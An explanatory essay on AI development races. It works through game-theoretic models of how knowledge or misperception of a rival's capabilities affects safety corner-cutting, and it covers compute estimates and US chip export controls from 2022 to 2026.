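# Misjudging a Rival's Progress in an AI Race: When Knowledge, Secrecy and False Estimates Raise the Danger

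## What does it mean to misjudge a rival in a technology race?

In a technology race, states or companies compete to be the first to develop a powerful new technology, and coming first brings a large advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to launch a satellite in the 1950s, and American and Chinese companies now compete to build the most capable AI. The side that is ahead is the leader, the other is the laggard, and the distance between them is the gap. Neither side can observe the gap directly, so each has to estimate it from what the rival publishes, sells, claims or fails to hide. A side misjudges its rival when it gets that estimate wrong.

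### Safety against speed

A wrong estimate matters most when the technology is dangerous. The disaster risk is the probability that the technology causes a catastrophe that harms every side, including the builder. Builders can lower this risk by testing, checking and holding back, but these take time and staff that could have gone into winning. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, is an early case. Some of its physicists feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager recount in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) that the team's calculations made this look improbable, but the worry lasted until the first test. The government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got with its own bomb.

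Each side in a technology race is tempted to cut corners. If it skips a month of testing, it keeps the whole benefit of its better chance of winning, while everyone shares the harm if the technology goes wrong. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short mathematical model of an AI race, describes how each team trims its precautions a little in response to the others, until nobody gains from trimming further. How far they trim depends partly on enmity (e), which is how much worse it is for a team if a rival succeeds than if it succeeds itself. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins and has no reason to take risks for speed. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

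The risk each side takes also depends on how large it believes the gap to be. Suppose a company's new AI system needs six months of safety testing, and its rival will not test at all. If the company is a year ahead, it can run every test and still finish first. If it is two months ahead, it has to choose between the last four months of tests and winning. If it is a year ahead but believes it is only two months ahead, it will probably cut the tests and take an unnecessary risk, since it would have won anyway. The true gap strongly affects who wins, but it cannot guide the company's decision about testing because the company does not know it.

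A laggard also has to act on its belief, but the effect of an error is harder to predict. If it thinks it is hopelessly behind, it may drop out, which leaves the leader free to be careful. If it dreads the rival's victory enough, it may instead abandon its own precautions.

### Not knowing, knowing and being wrong

Suppose a government is six months behind its rival in a technology race. If it thinks the gap could be anything from zero to two years, it is uncertain. If it thinks the gap is six months, it knows. If it is sure the gap is eighteen months, it has a misperception, which is a false belief about a rival. An uncertain government has a reason to hedge and to pay for better intelligence, but a government with a misperception has much less reason to do either because it thinks it already knows the gap.

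Uncertainty and misperception are harder to separate in practice, because intelligence estimates usually come as ranges, and a range can miss the true value. If analysts put the gap at twelve to twenty-four months and it is actually six, they are uncertain about its size, but they also misperceive it because their range excludes the true figure.

Race models usually compare three cases. With no information, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, every team knows every team's capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the no-information case. Organisations knew what money and talent they had, but they could not tell how capable they were of building AI because they did not know how hard it was or which route would lead to it.

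Nobody is mistaken in any of these three cases. A team that does not know its rival's capability still knows the range of possible capabilities and how likely each one is. The models can therefore compare secrecy with openness, but a team that holds a false belief needs separate treatment. Even specialists confuse ignorance with false belief. Emery-Xu and colleagues classify the missile race of the 1950s as a case of private information, in which the United States knew its own strength but not its rival's. Yet by their own account, the US Air Force privately and wrongly estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, which is a good deal worse than not knowing.

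True information can also do damage. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables somebody to cause it. Obvious examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal virus and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In a race, the hazardous information can be as simple as who is ahead and by how much. Armstrong and colleagues borrow the term for their finding that more knowledge of capabilities can raise the risk of disaster.

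Bostrom limits the term "information hazard" to harm from true information. He explicitly excludes harm from falsehoods, such as the belief that a cancer-causing drug is safe. A false alarm about a rival's progress is therefore not an information hazard, however much harm it causes. The distinction matters in practice because secrecy, the natural response to an information hazard, also allows misperceptions to persist.

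### Four errors

Either side can overestimate or underestimate the gap between them, so there are four possible errors. The two examples in the left-hand column are invented, and the other two are historical.

| Who is mistaken | Takes the gap to be larger than it is | Takes the gap to be smaller than it is |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | A company one month ahead looks only at its rival's released products and believes that it is a year ahead. | Around 1960 many American officials believed in a Soviet lead in long-range missiles, while the United States was in fact ahead. |
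| Laggard | A state six months behind takes a rival's boast at face value and believes that it is three years behind. | Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the United States underestimated Soviet progress. |

A leader that overestimates its rival thinks the gap between them is smaller than it is, while a laggard that does so thinks the gap is larger than it is. So knowing that a government overestimated its rival is not enough to predict what it will do next. One also has to know where the government stood in the race and where it thought it stood.

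An error can also be big enough to reverse which side seems to be ahead. Americans who believed in a "missile gap," for example, thought the United States was behind when it was ahead.

A false belief about a rival's progress does not always raise the risk of disaster. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between the 1970s and 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that its rivals did not start programmes in response because they did not know how far behind they were. If so, their badly mistaken estimates prevented a regional arms race. This is only one case, though, and the rivals may have had other reasons to hold back.

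### A gap in what?

When people say that one side is ahead in AI, they may be comparing any of several things, including compute (the computing power available to train and run AI models), the best models each side has released, and the best models each side has built, released or not. The gap in these internal models matters most in a race to build something first, but outsiders cannot see it. They can test released models, but the gap there may be larger or smaller than the internal one, since a company may hold a finished model back for safety tests, for its own use or for commercial reasons. If the leader holds its models back for longer than the laggard does, the race looks closer from outside than it is.

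The gap between rivals can also be measured in time, usually as the number of months since the leader had the capabilities the laggard has now. This number depends on the pace of progress as well as the distance in capability. If the leader's progress doubles in speed, the same distance corresponds to half as many months. The lag also describes the past, so a laggard whose models match the leader's from eight months ago may need more or less than eight months to reach the leader's present level, depending on what it does next and with what resources.

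These gaps can differ in size. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That share does not by itself show how capable their models were or how many months behind they were.

### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Analysts still rely heavily on compute to judge a rival's progress because developers need it at every stage, from research and training to serving users. A side with very little of it will struggle to build or run the strongest models. Outsiders can also roughly count compute, while they have much less evidence about a model that stays inside a company. AI chips are physical goods from a small number of makers, and Epoch AI can estimate who owns them from company accounts, capital spending, industry analysts' figures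 and the size of data centres.

Chips differ in speed, so a count needs a common unit. The H100 is a processor for AI data centres made by the American company Nvidia. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one such chip, going by its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which means calculations on short numbers of eight binary digits each. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the conversion:

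H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 chip, for example, can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI estimated Google's total holdings in April 2026 at around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute.

H100e is based on a chip's peak speed on its specification sheet, and real workloads may fall well short of that. By rated speed, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, but Epoch AI cautions that the rating may not reflect real-world performance. The unit also uses 8-bit arithmetic, which can understate the advantage of newer chips. IFP, an American think tank, notes that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are substantially more powerful than the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100,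 when the comparison uses 4-bit arithmetic. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. So two countries with equal H100e totals could differ a good deal in what their chips can do, and the one with newer chips would probably be better off.

A bigger problem is that developers can use chips they don't own, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts use separately from ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies. Chinese developers can rent too, including from data centres outside China, a practice known as remote access. The 5% figure leaves out both this rented compute and smuggled chips.

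A developer could know exactly how much compute each side uses and still not know who has the better model. Developers with better algorithms or data get more out of the same chips, and each has to divide its chips between training new models and serving customers. A leader that assumes its lead in capability is as large as its lead in compute may therefore make the first error in the table and believe it has more time than it does.

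### US export controls, 2022 to 2026

American policy directly affects the compute gap. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, including the H100. Nvidia designed modified versions for Chinese customers, BIS restricted those in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. In the spring of 2025 the Trump administration also began to require a licence for the H20, and by August it had approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could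 sell China the more advanced H200, and in January 2026 BIS began to review applications case by case, alongside a 25% tariff described in the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips Sold to China* (2026). China then restricted imports of the H200. By November 2026, when Nvidia said that it had stopped its licensed shipments, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The controls also cover chips outside China. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, and BIS reaffirmed this requirement in May 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also requires licences for chips in data centres anywhere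 that give such companies significant remote access, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

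## Why can knowing a rival's capabilities raise the risk?

In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing rivals' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster because two teams that discover they are nearly level have a strong reason to drop their precautions. Working through the model shows that this result holds only under certain conditions.

### The rules of the race

Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety:

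score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the technology first, and it avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. If the winner chose a safety level of s = 0.7, the disaster risk is 30%.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the two.

The importance of capability, µ, determines how much cutting corners can help a team win. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by at most 1. If µ = 4, capabilities can differ by as much as 4, so cutting corners often makes no difference to who wins. If µ = 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats even the most capable team that takes all of them.

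Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The derivations below are for two teams.

### No information

Since neither team knows any capability, both are in the same position and choose the same safety level s. Each wins half the time.

Suppose one team trims its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its score rises by ε, and its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Whenever the trim turns a loss into a win, the team gets s instead of (1 − e)s, a gain of es. The expected benefit is therefore ε × es/µ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now wins with slightly less safety, at an expected cost of ε/2. Trimming stops paying when the benefit equals the cost:

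es/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1

At e = 1 and µ = 4 the formula gives 2, so both teams take complete precautions and the disaster risk is zero. Ignorance does not guarantee safety, though, because with the same e and µ = 1, both teams choose s = 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster.

### Private information

When each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's, more capable teams choose more safety. A strong team would probably win without cutting corners, so cutting them mostly makes its own victory more dangerous. A weak team has less to lose because it would rarely win otherwise.

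To find out how fast, suppose that safety rises by k for each unit of capability, so that s = kx. A team with capability x wins whenever its rival is weaker, which happens with probability x/µ. Trimming by ε therefore has an expected cost of ε × x/µ. The benefit is again es times the extra chance of winning, but that extra chance is now larger. A slightly stronger rival spends part of its advantage on safety, so its score is higher by only 1 − k per unit of capability. A trim of ε is then enough to overtake rivals that are up to ε/(1 − k) stronger. Setting benefit equal to cost and cancelling ε and µ gives:

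es/(1 − k) = x, so k = 1/(1 + e) and s = x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1

The stronger team always wins in this case, so the race is dangerous only when both teams are weak. At e = 1, a team needs a capability of 2 before it takes complete precautions. If µ = 4, both teams fall short of 2 in a quarter of races, and the average risk in those races is one third. The overall disaster risk is therefore 1/4 × 1/3, or about 0.08.

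### Public information

If each team knows its own capability and its rival's, the gap between the two is what matters. The leader wants to be safe, but each precaution lowers its score and makes the leader easier to overtake.

Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the laggard must make up the whole gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − gap. It would then win and get a payoff of about s − gap. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays if s − gap is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > gap/e. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which the laggard has no reason to overtake:

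s = gap/e, up to a maximum of 1

At e = 1, a leader with a gap of 0.2 is limited to a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% risk of disaster. With a gap of 1 or more, it can take complete precautions. If µ = 4, the gap is below 1 in about 44% of races, and the average risk in those races is about 52%. The overall risk is therefore about 23%, nearly three times the risk with private information.

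### Which case is more dangerous?

The table compares the three cases for two different races.

| Information | Winner's safety (maximum 1) | Disaster risk at e = 1, µ = 4 | Disaster risk at e = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | µ/(2e) | 0 | 0 |
| Private | x/(1 + e) | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Public | gap/e | 0.23 | 0.42 |

In the right-hand column, public information is safer than private information because lower enmity helps much more when capabilities are public. With public information, a capability gap of e is enough for complete precautions, so at e = 0.5 and µ = 1 a quarter of races are entirely safe. With private information, a team needs a capability of 1 + e, which is more than 1 if the teams mind losing at all. At µ = 1 no team can reach that level, and even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only two thirds. This happens because the weakest possible team cannot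 win without cutting corners on safety and has nothing to lose by trying. Teams just above it cut corners to stay ahead of it, and so on up the range.

Public information becomes the more dangerous case again as µ rises. For two teams, and for µ of at least 1 + e, the formulas imply that it is riskier than private information when:

µ > ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e)

The threshold is about 1.7 at e = 0.5 and about 4.1 at e = 0.1. Emery-Xu and colleagues print this condition with (1 + e) cubed instead of squared, but the cube does not follow from the 2013 formulas.

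The range of capabilities, µ, matters so much because private information is dangerous only if both teams are weak, while public information is dangerous whenever they are close in capability. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close. At e = 1, doubling µ from 4 to 8 cuts the risk to a quarter with private information (from 0.08 to 0.02), but only to about half with public information (from 0.23 to 0.12).

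At high µ, adding more teams widens the difference in risk between public and private information. At e = 1 and µ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk with private information from about 1.3% to 0.5%, because five teams are rarely all weak. With public information, the risk rises from about 10% to 22%, because the top two of five teams are more likely to be close in capability.

Armstrong and colleagues state their finding more broadly in the abstract of their report than in the body. According to the abstract, danger increases "the more teams know about each others' capabilities (and about their own)." In the body, they acknowledge that public information can be safer than private information when e and µ are both low. They kept the broad claim in the abstract of the 2016 journal version and added only a general proviso about whether the results would persist in more realistic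 models. In their model, having no information is never riskier than having private or public information.

### The average race and a particular race

The risks of 0.08 and 0.23 are averages over every pair of capabilities the teams might have, so they are the right figures for judging a rule that the teams adopt before anyone knows who is ahead. For a particular pair, the risk can be very different. Here are four possible races at e = 1 and µ = 4.

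| Capabilities of the two teams | Gap in capability | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 and 3.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 and 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3.5 and 1.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The top row is the strongest case for secrecy. Two highly capable teams take complete precautions if each knows only its own strength, but they cut almost all of them if they learn how close they are. In the third row, openness removes the danger, because the leader would otherwise cut precautions even though its rival is no threat. So an adviser who already knows the gap between the teams should not rely on the average to decide whether revealing it would be dangerous.

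### Does the result survive more realistic assumptions?

Teams in the model choose their safety level once and never react to each other. Real developers can slow down, watch what a rival does and speed up again, so they can use information in ways the model leaves out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of the safety research. The firms can sometimes keep to a safe pace without outside enforcement, because each expects that if it speeds up, the other will start racing.

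This arrangement depends on each firm noticing when the other breaks away. If new capabilities stay hidden inside a firm for six months before release, the firm could race for that long before its rival saw any sign of it. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the cheating firm would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed development. A longer delay makes cheating more attractive. At intermediate levels of danger, Fudenberg and Koh find a maximum delay beyond which the firms can no longer sustain restraint, so hiding capabilities makes the race more dangerous in their model.

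More visibility does not always help, even when firms can react. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, models firms that can never restart development once they stop. If firms take too long to detect that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster. But if each firm has only moderate trust that its rival is rational, faster detection can also increase the danger, because each may prefer to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. This can eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop at once.

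The 2013 model lets each developer choose only once, which is probably its most serious limitation as a guide to AI policy. In the model, information means knowing a rival's fixed strength, whereas Fudenberg and Koh are concerned with knowing what a rival is doing. Two developers could in principle verify that both had paused without learning exactly how capable the other was.

Some evidence also suggests that people respond to events during a race. In an exploratory analysis, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' unsafe choices depended on their position and on earlier play. Their measured appetite for risk did not significantly predict those choices once the analysis controlled for these factors.

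The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since it requires teams to understand the research process perfectly. It is also a large part of why close races are so dangerous in the model, because a tiny cut in safety can decide the winner. If luck matters enough, cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning much less, and public information can be safer than private information even when enmity is high.

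In the model, only the winner's precautions also affect the risk. Armstrong and colleagues justify this by defining a team that causes a disaster with its AI before anyone else has built an AI as having "won" the race. That works for a single event but less well for a race with many dangerous tests. With public information and no luck, the laggard's safety level is only 1 − e times the leader's. At e = 1 the laggard takes no precautions, which is harmless in the model only because the laggard loses.

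Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model so that the loser's precautions count too, and the risk rises in all three information cases. Each side has less reason to be careful when part of the danger comes from the other. In a race with no information and no luck, at e = 1 and µ = 2, both teams take complete precautions if only the winner's safety counts. If both teams' safety counts equally, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5, and the disaster risk rises from 0 to 0.5.

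*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which either side can deploy a risky technology over many periods. When enmity is high, the danger comes from a laggard that can win only by cutting corners, and the shared risk then falls if the laggard catches up. In the 2013 model with public information, by contrast, a closer race between hostile rivals is always at least as dangerous as one with a wider gap.

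Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that giving every team the same enmity is a simplification. If enmity varied, their derivation for public information suggests that the e in gap/e would be the laggard's, because the leader sets its safety level just low enough to stop the laggard from overtaking. A leader that would not much mind losing would therefore still have to cut corners if the laggard dreaded the leader's victory.

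The sides may also differ in how much they fear a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) points out that the original model assumes a disaster affects every team equally. When Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption, a state that fears disaster less takes fewer precautions, and its more cautious rival responds by taking fewer too.

Finally, the model treats capability as fixed, whatever the teams know. In practice, the ways of learning about a rival often help a team catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that spying probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb programme by a year or two. At e = 1, a leader with a gap of 1 can take complete precautions. If espionage reveals the leader's capability and also halves the gap, the leader's safety level falls to 0.5. The model leaves out this danger of leaks, which does not apply to a disclosure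 that shows how capable a system is without showing how to build it.

### Secrecy and trust

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to keep their knowledge private when capability matters a lot or enmity is high. In a footnote, they add that such secrecy can interfere with building trust, which makes agreements between teams harder to reach. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing is itself likely to promote secrecy and would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

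In the model, lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases, except where the risk is already zero. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Bova and colleagues analyse a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, which affects a firm's safety choice in the same way as lower enmity.

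In the model, openness would have to create considerable trust between the teams to make up for its dangers. With enmity e = 1 and µ = 4, the risk is 0.23 under public information and 0.08 under private information. If openness halved enmity to 0.5, the risk would still be 0.12. Enmity would have to fall to about 0.34 for the risk under openness to drop to 0.08.

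## When does openness about capabilities make a race safer?

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the 2013 model, so that a higher score makes winning more likely but not certain. They conclude that public information about capabilities is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead almost settles it. Their model shows why close rivals may keep some of their precautions. But their conclusion about openness depends on a formula for private information that appears to be wrong, and correcting it makes private information safer than public information in less decisive races.

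### Adding luck to the race

A team's score is still its capability minus its safety. Its chance of winning now follows a logistic contest function, a standard way for economists to turn effort into a probability of success:

chance that team 1 wins = exp(m × score₁) ÷ [exp(m × score₁) + exp(m × score₂)]

Here exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness. Only the difference between the scores matters, so the formula simplifies to 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−m × lead)].

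| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Chance of winning with a lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 52% | 73% |
| m = 6 | 65% | 99.8% |
| m = 50 | 99% | Almost 100% |

At m = 0, each team is equally likely to win, so cutting safety gains nothing. As m grows without limit, the team with even the smallest lead becomes certain to win, as in the 2013 model.

The last column shows how strong these values are. A team gets a lead of 1 by dropping every precaution when an equally capable rival takes all of them. Even at m = 6, that team wins 998 races in 1,000.

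### Close races and unequal races

With public information, the trimming argument from the 2013 model still works, but luck changes the benefit. A team with a chance P of winning pays ε × P for a tiny trim, ε, in its safety level, s. In return, its chance of winning rises by ε × mP(1 − P), and each extra win is worth s − (1 − e)s′, where s′ is the rival's safety level. Trimming stops paying when cost and benefit balance:

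m(1 − P)(s − (1 − e)s′) = 1

If the teams are exactly level, P is one half and both choose s = 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.9, they choose a safety level of 0.37 when m = 6 and take complete precautions when m is below about 2.2. If luck played no part, level teams would take no precautions.

Luck has the opposite effect when the teams are far apart, because the laggard still cuts most of its precautions and luck sometimes lets it win. These are the results for three capability gaps at e = 0.9.

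| Gap in capability | Leader's safety, m = 6 | Laggard's safety, m = 6 | Leader's chance of winning, m = 6 | Disaster risk, m = 6 | Disaster risk without luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 50% | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 69% | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 80% | 0.25 | 0.11 |

So disclosure can either raise or lower the risk, as Emery-Xu and colleagues stress. Rivals compete less if they discover a wide gap between them, but cut safety to win if they discover a narrow one. Whether disclosure is dangerous on average depends on which discovery is more common and on how the same teams would have behaved without disclosure.

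### Does luck favour openness?

In an example with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues report that private information is riskier than public information when m is below 6 and less risky when m is above 6. Their explanation is that close rivals restore their precautions quickly as luck starts to matter, since a small lead no longer guarantees a win. Teams with private information respond more slowly because they never learn that a rival has almost no chance of winning.

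The differences in the example are small even on the published figures. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the same work, gives an average safety at m = 4 of 0.639 with private information and 0.689 with public information. At m = 7 the figures are 0.555 and 0.530. (The draft prints e = 0.2 beside them, but the public figure at m = 4 can be reproduced only with e = 0.9.) When luck plays no part, the 2013 formulas put the risk at about 0.495 with either private or public information, so the example happens to fall almost exactly where openness and secrecy are equally safe.

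A more serious problem is that the formula for private information disagrees with the other two when µ is close to zero. In that case all teams have practically the same capability and everybody knows it, so the three information cases should give the same answer. At e = 1, the formulas for no information and public information both give a safety level of 2/m, but the formula for private information gives about 1.39/m.

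The error seems to come from how the proof handles luck. It adds each team's luck to its capability and then lets the rival choose its safety according to the total, as if the rival could see its luck in advance. This exaggerates how much a team gains by cutting corners. In the model as described, a team knows only its capability, so it should weigh the same costs and benefits as before, averaged over all the rivals it might face:

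average of P = average of mP(1 − P)(s − (1 − e)s′)

This condition has no simple solution, but solving it numerically gives the approximate risks in the third column.

| Decisiveness (µ = 1.44, e = 0.9) | Private, published formula | Private, corrected | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 4 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| m = 7 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| No luck | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.495 |

After the correction, the reversal disappears. Public information is riskier at both values of m, and the two cases are equally risky only when luck plays no part. At m = 6, where the published risks cross, the corrected risk is about 0.35 with private information and 0.44 with public information.

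Luck can make public information more dangerous than private information. At e = 0.5 and µ = 1, without luck, the risk is 0.42 with public information and 0.56 with private information. With luck, at m = 6, the risk is about 0.19 with public information and 0.14 with private information. Two settings do not prove a general rule, but they remove the support for the claim that openness becomes safer as races become less decisive.

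This is probably because luck weakens the main danger of secrecy. Without luck, recklessness spreads from the weakest possible team, which has nothing to lose, to stronger ones. In the example with m = 6, the weakest team still wins about one race in eight, so it has something to lose and chooses a safety level of about 0.26. Stronger teams, which do not know whether a rival is close, choose much higher levels. If capabilities are public, two equally capable teams choose 0.37 however strong they are.

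Openness still helps some pairs of rivals. In the same example, if two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0, the risk with private information is about 0.38, because the stronger team doesn't know that its rival is weak. Disclosure cuts the risk to 0.17. But for two strong teams with capabilities of 1.4 and 1.3, disclosure raises the risk from below 0.1 to about 0.62. The case for openness is therefore strongest when a leader of modest capability is far ahead and doesn't know it.

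The race is still safest when no developer knows any capabilities, including its own. In the example, the risk is then 0.2 without luck and about 0.05 at m = 6. Nobody can choose this ignorance as a policy once developers have begun to learn how good they are.

### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In the version of the model where the loser's precautions count too, Emery-Xu and colleagues give the winner's safety a weight γ (gamma) between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's safety the rest:

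overall safety = γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety

At γ = 1 this is the original model. At γ = 0.5 both sides count equally.

Spreading the responsibility raises the risk partly because losers tend to be less careful. In the race with a gap of 0.8 and m = 6, the leader's safety is 0.86 and the laggard's is 0.29. If both teams' safety levels count equally, overall safety is 0.58, and disaster risk rises from 0.25 to 0.42 before either team changes its behaviour.

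Both teams then become less careful as well. With no information and no luck, the formula for the safety level becomes:

s = µ[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)]/(2e), up to a maximum of 1

At µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the safety level falls from 0.80 at γ = 1 to 0.62 at γ = 0.75 and 0.44 at γ = 0.5. Economists call this a public-good problem because everyone benefits from a team's caution, but only that team reduces its chance of winning by being cautious.

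Risk also rises steadily with the loser's weight in the paper's simulations for public information at m = 5 and m = 10, which do not depend on the faulty formula. In the simulations, enmity does more damage when a race is decisive and both sides' safety counts.

For AI, the right weight γ depends on how the race ends. Emery and colleagues suggest that γ is close to 1 if one developer suddenly finds a new algorithm while everyone else is still running fairly safe systems. If progress is gradual, the other developers will also have powerful systems by the end, and γ will be nearer to one half. Even a value of one half may be too optimistic, because the two weights add up to 1. The model therefore divides a fixed amount of danger between the teams, whereas a second developer running its own tests could add to the total.

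### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with four cases, sorted by what the rivals knew and how far apart they were in the race. The table shows their judgement of the risk the laggard took.

| Case | Information | Gap with a capable leader | Risk taken by the laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's nuclear programme | Private | Small | Low |
| Race for long-range missiles in the 1950s | Private | Large | High |
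| Space race after Sputnik | Public | Small | High |
| States in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |

The four cases fit the pattern, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they cannot show how often it holds. Each also has other explanations. Argentina and Brazil, for instance, had the technical ability to pursue a bomb but did not race to build one. The paper attributes this to a wide and publicly known gap, but the treaty also offered technology to states that stayed out of the race, and a weapons programme risked strong international retaliation.

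It is also doubtful that the model predicts this case, because every state in it races and chooses only how carefully to do so. The paper lists the decision to stay out as a subject for future work. In the model, a laggard that knows it is far behind becomes less careful. In the race at m = 6, its safety falls from 0.37 when the teams are level to 0.29 when the gap is 0.8. The race becomes safer because the leader is careful and usually wins.

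South Africa is also hard to place in the table. The paper names the two superpowers as South Africa's hostile opponents, but both were far ahead of it. If the relevant rivals are instead states without a bomb, the paper gives no evidence for "small". The paper also calls South Africa's weapons thermonuclear, but they were simpler fission bombs.

The missile race fits the private-information case only loosely, because the United States held a false belief about the Soviet Union. The missile and space races are also better evidence that rivals speed up than that the danger rises. The United States hurried its satellite programme after Sputnik, and a launch attempt failed in December 1957, but a failed satellite launch does not harm every side. Testing the model would require knowing which precautions each state dropped and how much this raised the chance of a shared disaster.

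None of the four cases measures decisiveness either, so the authors turn to the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long a bomb would take. Spending on the Manhattan Project then rose sharply, reaching 0.4% of American GDP by 1944. The authors infer that decisiveness had risen and safety suffered as a result.

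That is plausible, but the war had also grown much larger, and the United States had joined it. Fear of a German victory could explain both the secrecy and the haste. Certainty that a bomb will work is also different from decisiveness, because two projects may both be sure to succeed while illness, accidents or a bad design choice determine which finishes first.

### Is frontier AI a decisive race?

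Emery and colleagues argue that whether openness makes a race safer depends on where progress comes from. If known methods can produce a transformative AI system with enough compute, the developer with more compute has a good chance of building it first. The race is even more decisive if the crucial abilities appear suddenly at a certain scale. If progress requires new ideas, and finding them means searching many unpromising routes, a weaker team may find them first by luck.

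Some recent figures on compute favour the first view. Chinese companies have only about 5% of the world's AI compute, which would put them at a severe disadvantage in a race that depended on compute alone. Hardware looks less decisive among American companies. Google owns far more chips than OpenAI or Anthropic, yet both are among the leading developers, so owning the most chips is not enough to leave everyone else behind. This is only weak evidence for the importance of luck or ideas, because rented compute narrows the difference in hardware.

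Such comparisons concern a lead in capability. Decisiveness also affects how much a developer gains by cutting safety, as does how much precautions slow it down. If two AI developers are equally capable, but one takes every precaution and the other takes none, the careless one wins 99.8% of the time at m = 6. Equally capable rivals with e = 0.9 start to cut their precautions only if the careless one would win more than about 90% of the time.

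Those thresholds are high. If full precautions delay a system by two weeks while luck in research can shift its completion date by a year, the careless developer will win only slightly more than half of the races, and m is far below 2. If testing takes six months and rivals usually finish within a few weeks of each other, m could easily be above 6. A developer can therefore make a race less decisive, in the model's sense, by speeding up safety work.

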